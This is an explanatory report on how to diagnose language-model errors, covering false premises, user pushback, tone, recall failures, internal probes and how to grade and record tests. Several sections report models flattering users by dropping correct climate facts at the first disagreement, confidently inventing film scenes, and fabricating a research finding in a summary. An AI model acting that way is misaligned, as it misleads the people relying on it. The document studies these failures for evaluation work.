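Familiarity probably explains much of this gap. The training text contains many rebuttals of vaccine myths, but nobody publishes a statement that a made-up package doesn't exist. Invented film scenes pose the same problem. QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026) describes how a researcher asked ChatGPT about a nonexistent scene in *Good Will Hunting* that referred to Hitler, and ChatGPT confidently described it. The researcher's group then tested five leading models with invented scenes from films and novels. Stuff (2026) reports that Claude resisted best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

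### Do correct answers survive disagreement?

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of how models respond to pressure on climate science. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that the models had answered 88–96% of questions about established facts correctly, depending on the test. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes how they began with simple disagreement and moved on to claims of expertise and fabricated evidence.

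Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that every model gave way on some answers when users pushed back, and that some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points, and about 80% of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

These figures imply that disagreement alone overturned roughly a quarter of the answers (80% of 31–35 points is 25–28 points) and that more than half never changed under pressure. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, overstated the result when she told UN News that models can reverse their answer in eight out of ten cases of pushback, because the 80% refers only to answers that changed.

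A quarter is still a lot, because a user who merely disagrees has given the model no reason to change its answer. Fabricated evidence is a harder case, because a model can't always check a study that a user describes, and it should sometimes change its mind in response to new evidence. But claims of expertise and fabricated evidence together account for only about a fifth of the changes.

The experiment challenged only correct answers, so every changed answer made the results worse. But a model that changes its answers when challenged can also correct its mistakes. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes an experiment on seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in which four corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. To tell whether a model is judging the challenge well or just agreeing,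 a tester should challenge right and wrong answers in the same words and compare how often each kind changes. Asking the model to answer again, without disagreeing, would show how many answers change by chance.

In the Arizona experiment, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that a user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, which fits the contrast between vaccine myths and fictional packages. DeepSeek-R1 was rated the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

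Some models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. Their results depend on when the tester stops, so recording every reply is better than recording only the last one.

Models don't always change their answer when a user correctly disputes it. In the study of invented film scenes, models sometimes defended a scene they had made up even after the user challenged it with facts.

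### Does the user's tone matter?

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, tested tone by adding a single word to each of 900 questions on science, mathematics and academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or an insult of varying strength. They gave the questions to seven models at temperature zero and allowed only one token for each answer. They then repeated the experiment without that limit. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the models:

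| Model and answer format | No added word | Polite word | Random word | Strongest insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, one token | 64.7% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, free answer | 76.2% | 75.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one token | 59.1% | 59.9% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, free answer | 79.4% | 80.4% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, one token | 24.4% | 19.9% | 15.7% | 15.6% |
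| Gemma 2 2B, free answer | 13.3% | 15.5% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

In six of the seven models, adding a random word to the end of the question lowered accuracy more than adding the strongest insults. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the stray word rather than from rudeness. The researchers emphasise that accuracy falls as insults get stronger, but this happened in only four of the models.

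The one-token limit also exaggerates the effect. Across all seven models and five types of word, 24 of the 35 changes in accuracy were statistically significant with the limit and only four without it. Gemini's large drop came mostly from mathematics problems, where its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 50.2% with the strongest insults. These problems take several steps, which a model can't write out in a single token.

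When GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer freely, the strongest insults lowered their accuracy by 0.9 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. With drops this small, an insult in the prompt is unlikely to be the cause of a particular wrong answer. These were the newest models in the test, but both date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about how tone affects current models.

Demanding an answer more forcefully doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Tone Matters* (2026) tested three small models that interpret images, using prompts at five levels of intensity. Neither the number of hallucinations nor their severity rose steadily, and the models reacted differently to the most coercive prompts.

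### Confident users and short answers

A confident user may influence a model more than a rude one, because confidence suggests which answer the user expects. *Phare* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, covers this effect in English, French and Spanish. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* measured how often models debunked controversial claims presented in tones from unsure to very confident. The Decoder reports that many models made more errors when the user sounded overly confident. Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models were more resistant.

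Requests for short answers also increased errors in most of the models. DIGIT quotes Giskard's researchers as saying that, in the most extreme cases, these requests caused "a 20% drop in hallucination resistance", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score. One likely reason is that correcting a false claim takes more words than going along with it.

A tester can check for this by asking the same question with and without the request for brevity. If the request is in the operator's hidden instructions, neither the user's question nor the model alone explains the error.

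These results come from models available in early 2025. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* found that newer models were not consistently better at avoiding hallucinations. That is a reason to keep testing for these effects, but it doesn't show how large they are now. The climate experiment is better evidence about recent models, but it covers pressure, not tone or length.

### Who should answer for the error?

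The paired test can show that a false premise triggered an error, but not whether the user or the model was at fault. One view is that the user introduced the falsehood and the model answered the question it received. This view is most convincing when the model had no way to detect the falsehood, as with a fabricated study it couldn't look up. People also knowingly ask questions with false assumptions, for example when writing fiction, and wouldn't want a correction each time.

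The other view is that a reliable answerer should correct the user. People ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they are unlikely to notice their own false assumptions. Developers can also address the problem. Zeng and colleagues found that training on examples of faulty prompts made models better at handling them, and Giskard takes some models' resistance to false claims as a sign that training can make models less likely to agree with them.

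If a user sincerely asks about a fact and the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question, the second view is stronger. The user's wording triggered the error, but only the model had the information to prevent it.

The choice affects which model looks better in an evaluation. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions in a neutral form and in a form with a false premise, with these invented results:

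| Neutral question | False premise | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Corrects it | 50 | 60 |
| Right | Accepts it | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong | Corrects it | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong | Accepts it | 15 | 25 |

Evaluators who hold users responsible for false premises would count only wrong answers to neutral questions. Model A would then have an error rate of 20% and Model B one of 35%. Evaluators who expect models to correct users would count every accepted false premise as an error, and Model B would then do better, with an error rate of 30% compared with 45% for Model A.

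A third option is to count accepted false premises only among the questions that a model answered correctly in neutral form. Model A accepted 30 of 80 (37.5%) and Model B 5 of 65 (7.7%). This comes closest to measuring the effect of misleading wording, because it excludes most of the cases where the model may have lacked the fact. But it also excludes many errors that users would see, since Model B accepted another 25 false premises on questions it did not answer correctly in neutral form.

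Giskard's second benchmark counts agreement with a false premise as a failure by the model, but scores it separately from the ability to state correct facts. Separate scores are better than a single total because readers can decide whether to blame the model or the question for that agreement.

Evaluators also need to specify the correct response to a mistaken user. Two summaries of the same study of 24 models differ on this. Science Media Centre Spain describes the models as failing to recognise users' false beliefs, while Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes them as failing to correct those beliefs. Suppose a user believes that Johansson voiced the snake in 1967 and asks the model to confirm that they believe this. A plain "yes" would pass a test of whether the model recognises the belief but fail a test of whether it corrects it.

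## Did the model know the fact it got wrong?

Blaming a model for accepting a false premise makes most sense if the model had the fact it needed. The same issue comes up when a clear, neutral question gets a wrong answer. People often say that the model "made it up", but that phrase covers three different failures. Suppose a model names Idris Elba as the voice of the snake in Disney's 1967 film:

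| Failure | What happened | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned who voiced the snake, and guessed | A source, or a reply of "I don't know" |
| Recall failure | The model learned "Sterling Holloway" but didn't produce it here | A different prompt, or more reasoning before the answer |
| Learned falsehood | The training text named Elba, and the model repeats it | A source, or better training text |

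These failures can overlap. A model trained on the popular but false story about Rosa Parks and the accurate one about Claudette Colvin may have learned both, and the prompt may affect which one it states.

### Errors without knowledge and errors despite it

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated missing knowledge from recall failure by testing each model in two stages. The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

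In the first stage, the researchers established what each model knew by asking it every question six times, once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5, always after three worked examples. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it gave the reference answer all six times, and as lacking it if it never did. Few questions fell in between. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same three models were right every time on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions, and right only some of the time on 3–5%.

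In the second stage, the researchers took the facts that a model knew and tried to induce errors. They left the question alone and changed the text in front of it. These are the shares of known facts that the three models then got wrong:

| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request in the voice of an invented character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
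| A story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The first row is the most informative because nothing in its prompt is misleading. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful. The instruction may not have caused the error, since the new prompt also had one worked example instead of three.

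The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This instruction corrected 9–51% of the errors models had made despite knowing the fact, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors on facts they seemed to lack. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The first group contains only facts the model had already stated under another prompt, so changing the prompt again was always more likely to help with those errors.

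Six failures are also weaker evidence than six successes, because a model may fail six times on a fact it can state under other conditions. The failures also don't show whether the model learned a falsehood or was guessing.

### Wrong answers given with high certainty

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer still fell on the "certain" side. In *HACK*, which used more ordinary prompts, the range was 9–43%.

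Those percentages depend on the cut-off, and any imperfect measure will put some errors on the wrong side of it. Regardless of the cut-off, about a fifth of these errors by Mistral's instruction-trained version had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. For the version without that training, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.5.

The confident errors also recurred across prompts. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between a model's errors under two different prompts, which is the number of errors common to both divided by the number that occurred with either. On Natural Questions, the overlap was 13–41% for confident errors, compared with 4–14% for equally large random samples of errors.

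A wrong answer that a model repeats confidently therefore looks like a learned falsehood, but the model may still give the right answer under another prompt. All the models in these studies are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The largest, Gemma 2 27B, was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

### Stored facts that models can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied the distinction to much stronger models. They built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each one in several ways. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. The test has three steps:

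1. **Is the fact stored?** The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In a second version, the same text ends in a question. These texts are typically about 100 words long and don't contain the answer. The fact counts as stored, or "encoded", if the model is right in more than half of eight attempts on either version.
2. **Can the model recall it?** The model answers four questions without the text. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each pair with one formal and one casual wording. The model knows the fact only if it is right more than half the time on all four.
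3. **Does thinking help?** The model answers the four questions again, but writes out intermediate steps first.

The results sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Stored? | Right on all four questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
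| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The questions are unusually clear, so they probably caused few of the errors. A model with Google Search tried each question, and the researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions had several answers or needed clarification. They then reviewed 237 facts by hand because four strong models had all failed at least one question about each, and removed 43 as faulty.

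The 13 models were four versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, and four sizes of Gemma 3. Together they produced more than four million answers. The strongest, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking.

Larger models mainly stored more facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training) to the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%. Recall failures became more common, peaking at 33% even with thinking, because the models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

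The test for recall is stricter than the test for storage, which makes recall look worse by comparison. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in one of two tries, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model answered each question correctly for 93% of facts and its failures were unrelated, it would answer all four correctly for only 75%. Some of the facts counted as stored may also be good guesses from the surrounding text, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. Facts that became public only after a model's training would be a useful control, because the model could get those right only by guessing or inference.

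Wikipedia is also a standard part of training text, so these figures don't apply to facts that have rarely appeared in print, such as a private person's birthday. For those, missing knowledge is still the more likely explanation.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more common for facts from little-read pages. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least-viewed pages with the fifth from the most-viewed. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the stored facts, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a strong model never learned the fact.

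All but one of the 13 models also did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text. For example, Wikipedia's article on Love and Money names the band first and the bassist later, so asking for the bassist follows the order of the text and asking for the band reverses it. GPT-5 answered both questions in the original direction correctly for 82.9% of stored facts, and both reversed questions for 74%. Researchers call this drop in accuracy the "reversal curse", and many have taken it as a sign that a model learns a link between two names in only one direction.

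Calderon and colleagues argue that the link exists in both directions and that only recall fails. When they offered four possible answers, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. This supports their view, but picking from a list can be easier for other reasons. In their example, the reversed question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again", which a model could rule out without knowing anything about Paterson.

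### What thinking changes

Models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall without thinking, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

This is surprising because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the intermediate text helps a model reach a fact it has stored, for example by recounting a band's early years before naming its first venue. The models trained to think also became more consistently right, which wouldn't happen if thinking only made their answers more varied and so gave them more chances to hit the right one. The Gemma 3 models had no such training, and the researchers told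 them to reason step by step. Three of the four then got more questions right at least once but fewer right nearly every time, so for them variety may be the better explanation.

Thinking can also introduce errors. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that thinking let models reach answers they otherwise couldn't, but that a model was more likely to give a false final answer if it had invented facts while thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. A single wrong answer with thinking on is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

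A tester can ask the same question several times with thinking off and several times with it on. If the model is reliably right only with thinking on, its errors with thinking off are most likely recall failures. The question has to be clear, because thinking could also change how the model interprets an ambiguous question.

### When a rewording fixes a clear question

When rewording a clear question fixes an error, the model may have known the fact but failed to recall it. In the Greenland example, the model had the fact and failed to produce it, which is a weakness of the model. Someone who only compared the prompts would attribute the error to the prompt, because only the text around the question changed.

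Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the formal and casual versions, and found no significant effect from wording alone after correcting for the number of tests. However, the tests compared how many questions a model got right with each wording, so gains on some facts could cancel out losses on others. Faghih and colleagues found that this happened when they reworded questions for GPT-4.1.

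If rewording a clear question without changing its meaning consistently improves the answer over repeated runs, the most likely cause of the error is a recall failure. The storage test can help confirm this for a single fact. For the snake question, the tester could take an encyclopedia article about the 1967 film, cut it off just before Holloway's name and let the model continue. Unlike the passage in a supplied-source test, this text must not contain the answer. If the model writes "Sterling Holloway", it has probably stored the fact. If it fails this test and also fails with thinking and on the reversed question, it probably lacks the fact. If it writes the same wrong name every time, a learned falsehood becomes more likely.

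### What a model's internal activity adds

All these tests rely on what a model writes. A model also computes long lists of numbers for every token it processes, and anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read them. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for facts that models hold but don't express. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and defined knowledge as

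K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on where the scores come from. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The researchers' example has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs:

| Source of the scores | Highest-scoring answer | K |
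|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

Averaged over the three models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the models' output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would have classed those facts as missing from the model.

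A successful probe shows that the numbers contain information related to the right answer. It doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes, because researchers trained the probe to find a pattern that the model's own computation may ignore. A probe may also pick up something other than the fact. Gekhman and colleagues point out that signs of uncertainty could reveal that an answer is wrong without revealing the right one. Comparing answers to the same question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A probe can also rank an answer above another without giving it a high probability. In the Volvo example, it gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8%.

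Reading the cause of an error from the numbers inside the model has worked only moderately well. In their 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues trained probes to sort answers into correct ones, errors without knowledge and errors despite knowledge. The probes were right about half the time in most settings and 60–70% of the time after the prompt with three wrong answers, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

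Changing a model's internal numbers is a stronger test than reading them. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues calculated the average difference between these numbers for correct answers and for errors, then added that difference while the model was answering. This technique, called steering, supplies no new facts about the question, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors where the model knew the answer and 5–7% of errors where it didn't. The gap supports classifying errors this way, but steering still failed to correct 79–87% of the errors on facts the models demonstrably knew. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether a model knows a fact when steering doesn't correct the error.

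### Circuits that recognise familiar names

Researchers have also looked for what inside a model determines whether it answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B processes names, such as those of athletes and films. They found internal patterns that differ between names the model can recall facts about and names it can't. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, they made the model refuse questions about familiar names and invent details about unfamiliar ones.

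Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of connected patterns makes the model decline to answer by default. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates a "known entity" pattern that suppresses the refusal. The invented name "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model replies that it lacks the information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" pattern, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

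The same thing can happen without intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the familiar name may still suppress the refusal, and the model then invents an answer. This error combines missing knowledge with a failure to decline, so either supplying the fact or making the model's signal of what it knows more accurate would fix it.

These interventions are good evidence that the circuit affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers, but they don't show how many of its everyday errors come from it. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the patterns it finds may be artefacts of the tools. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took researchers several hours. Users of commercial chatbots can't see the model's internal numbers, so they have to change the prompt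 and compare the answers.

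## How do researchers check an answer and record what they did?

Comparing a model's answers is only useful if the tester grades them correctly and keeps a record of the test.

### Opening the original source

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had co-written. According to the summary, the study proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study actually analysed poems from workshops about environmental change and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was his own.

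He now asks the model for the source of every number and statement he plans to repeat, and for the exact sentence that supports it. He opens the source himself, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a reference. Checking a figure takes him about two minutes, and reading the surrounding material takes perhaps ten.

Reading the text around the figure matters because a real source may not support the claim. Illingworth says that models now rarely give him invented references, but often present a correlation as a cause or otherwise overstate a finding. He cites a 2025 comparison in which summaries by three models were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as experts' summaries of the same 100 medical articles.

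### Choosing questions and repeating them

Professional fact-checkers often start from a falsehood they have already investigated, so they have evidence ready to check the answers against. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. NPR then compared the chatbots' answers and citations with NewsGuard's fact-check documents.

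For an analysis published in August, the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published fact checks on them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. When a model gave misinformation after the fact check was published, a tester would need its search results to tell whether it had failed to find the fact check or had found it but not used it.

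Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a longer project, in which the charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model makes the same mistake when it picks one film for the snake question without saying so.

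Repeating a question daily shows whether the answers change over time, but also asking it several times on one day would show how much of the change is chance.

*Comparison Between Oculoplastic Surgeons and Two Large Language Models*, a recent academic audit, compares surgeons' views on treating thyroid eye disease with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model the surgeons' questionnaire word for word three times on one day, in separate conversations. The answers were consistent, so the researchers analysed a representative one. However, three runs can easily miss an occasional error.

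An audit's error rate also depends on which questions the researchers choose. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports on a test of five chatbots in February 2025. The researchers picked five subjects, such as vaccines and stem cells, because misinformation about them is common, and asked ten questions on each. The error rate for ordinary health questions may well be lower, and newer models may do better on both kinds of question.

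### Adding a second judge

In the thyroid study, two investigators coded the answers independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two judges each mark 90 of 100 answers right and agree on 90 of the 100, pₒ is 0.90. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Kappa is much lower than the 90% agreement because the judges agree on only five of the ten answers that each marks wrong.

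High agreement doesn't prove the grades are right either, because both judges can make the same mistake, as Sadi and colleagues' graders did with requests for clarification. The team therefore needs to write the scoring rules before grading. For the snake question, a suitable rule would count a reply as right if it names Holloway for the 1967 film, even if it also names Johansson for the 2016 one. Requests for clarification would go in a separate category.

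Health researchers often use much broader criteria. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 health studies in which people judged models' answers. Most panels had five or fewer members, and the studies usually used five-point scales and criteria that the researchers had written themselves. The studies used "accuracy" and similar terms in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

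How well a model appears to perform can depend on the choice of scale. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* scores answers about heart attacks from Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on four established scales. The models did very well on two scales and showed clear weaknesses on the other two, because their answers were well structured but included little information about their sources.

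Blinding means hiding information that could bias the judge. To compare two wordings of a question, a tester can put all the answers in one list, shuffle it, and hide which model and wording produced each answer. The judge needs only the answer, the user's intended meaning and the scoring rules. Blinding is imperfect if an answer reveals where it came from, for example by repeating the year from the question.

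### How well do people and models spot errors?

A friendly or conversational style makes people less suspicious of false answers. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

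Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, likewise found that a warmer chatbot made people agree with more of its incorrect answers. All participants had access to fact-checking tools, but some always checked the answers and others never did. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Neither experiment tested trained judges, but both give good reason to grade answers against a source rather than by how convincing they sound.

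Models also judge claims poorly when they rely only on their training. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that, without outside help, leading models scored only about 0.1–0.3 out of 1 on macro F1, which averages performance across all possible verdicts. This measure counts confusing two similar verdicts as a full error, so the models may have been better at separating true from false. Reasoning and web search did not make them reliable, but high-quality evidence selected in advance helped.

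How closely model judges match human ones depends heavily on the task. Faghih and colleagues' automatic judges nearly always matched human judgments of whether two questions meant the same thing. In Zheng and colleagues' test, even the best checker accepted many claims that people had found unsupported. A model judge is therefore most useful for comparing short answers with a reference answer that a person has already checked.

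A person should still grade a random sample of the same answers. If the person and the model agree on all 30 answers in a sample, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

### What to write down

A usable record lets someone else repeat the test and notice what might have gone wrong:

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, including typos, attachments and any earlier messages |
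| System instructions | The full text if visible, and whether memory was on |
| Model | The developer, name and exact version, and whether the tester used a chatbot or sent prompts by program |
| Date | When each run took place |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level and any limit on length |
| Tools | Web search or other tools, with the documents they returned |
| Runs | The number of runs, and how the tester combined their results |
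| Outputs | Every answer in full, including refusals |
| Scoring | The reference answer, its source, the rules, the judges and what they couldn't see |

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, give examples of why the exact model version and prompt wording matter. The label "gpt-4o" could refer to any of at least three versions, released in May, August and November 2024. In one radiology study, replacing "Calculate" with "Determine" in a request for a liver-imaging category substantially changed the outputs.

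*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* is a good example of how to record an experiment. It gives the model's dated version (2025-08-07), the service that ran it, the dates of the experiments (17–23 August 2025), and the reasoning and length settings. The researchers also state that they cleared the conversation history before each patient's case.

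Users of a web chatbot can't record everything. *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* notes that its researchers couldn't change settings such as temperature when they used ChatGPT online. But they published their prompt and the dates, and reported that they submitted the cases in groups of five, so a reader can see that the model's answer to one case might have influenced its answer to the next.

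### Reporting guidelines and how often studies follow them

Park and colleagues' paper updates MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist for studies that measure the accuracy of language models in healthcare. The checklist's eight categories are the model, how researchers accessed it, the input data, any adaptation of the model, how they developed the prompts, how they submitted the prompts, how they handled randomness, and whether the test data were independent of the training data. TRIPOD-LLM, first published in July 2024, extends an older guideline for medical prediction models. It covers a research paper from title to conclusions and includes items that apply to any clinical AI study. MI-CLEAR-LLM goes into more detail on how researchers chose and ran the model.

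MI-CLEAR-LLM is the more practical of the two for tracing an error. It covers repeated runs and how to combine them, but it has no item for grading rules, blinding during grading, or publishing every output. Readers need every output to tell a persistent error from guessing.

Most studies leave out much of what these guidelines require. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024:

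| Detail reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

Of the 47 studies that compared models with human readers, only 20 mentioned whether those readers were blinded to the data. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, an analysis of studies in top medical journals found that only 15.1% adequately reported how they handled randomness.

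Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guidelines appeared. The share that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and no other item about the model or its settings changed significantly. This is weak evidence that the guidelines don't work, because the later period lasted only five months and researchers had probably finished many of those studies before the guidelines came out.

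### One wrong answer from start to finish

This case and all its counts are invented. A user asks "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", meaning the 1967 film, and the model answers "Scarlett Johansson". The tester uses the same model version and settings throughout, starts a new conversation for every run, and turns off memory and web search.

1. **Save the answer (no calls).** The tester copies the whole conversation and fills in the record. It contains no earlier messages. If the user had already mentioned the 2016 film, that message would be a likely cause of the error.

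2. **Check sources (no calls).** The 1967 cast list names Sterling Holloway, and the 2016 one names Johansson. The answer is wrong for this user but right for another film. If the model had said "Idris Elba", which is false for every version, the missing year would be a poor explanation.

3. **Repeat the question (25 calls).** The model answers "Johansson" 13 times, "Holloway" ten times and "Elba" twice, so 15 of the 25 answers (60%) are wrong. It never asks which film the user means. If only one answer had been wrong, the original error would look like an unlucky sample.

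4. **Reword it (40 calls).** The tester asks four rewordings that leave the film open, ten times each, and gets 6, 5, 7 and 6 wrong answers. That is again 60%, so the exact phrasing seems to matter little. Ten right answers in a row for one rewording would be hard to explain by chance (about 1 in 10,000 at a 60% error rate). The tester would then check whether that version hinted at 1967. If it didn't, the result would point to a weakness in the model.

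5. **List the readings (5 calls).** The model lists both Disney films each time the tester asks which versions of the story exist. A film catalogue adds the 1989 Japanese series. Of the 25 answers in step 3, 23 are right for one of the Disney films. If the 1967 film had been the only version, all 13 "Johansson" answers would have been the model's inventions.

6. **Supply the missing detail (50 calls).** With "released in 1967" added, the model answers "Holloway" 23 times and "Elba" twice. With "a famous story" added instead, 14 of 25 answers are wrong, so the extra length isn't what helped. If about 15 answers had still been wrong with the year, the tester would suspect that the model lacked the fact or couldn't recall it.

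7. **Supply a source (25 calls).** The tester adds the 1967 cast list to the completed question, and all 25 answers are right. If "Elba" had kept appearing, the model would be misusing a document that contained the answer.

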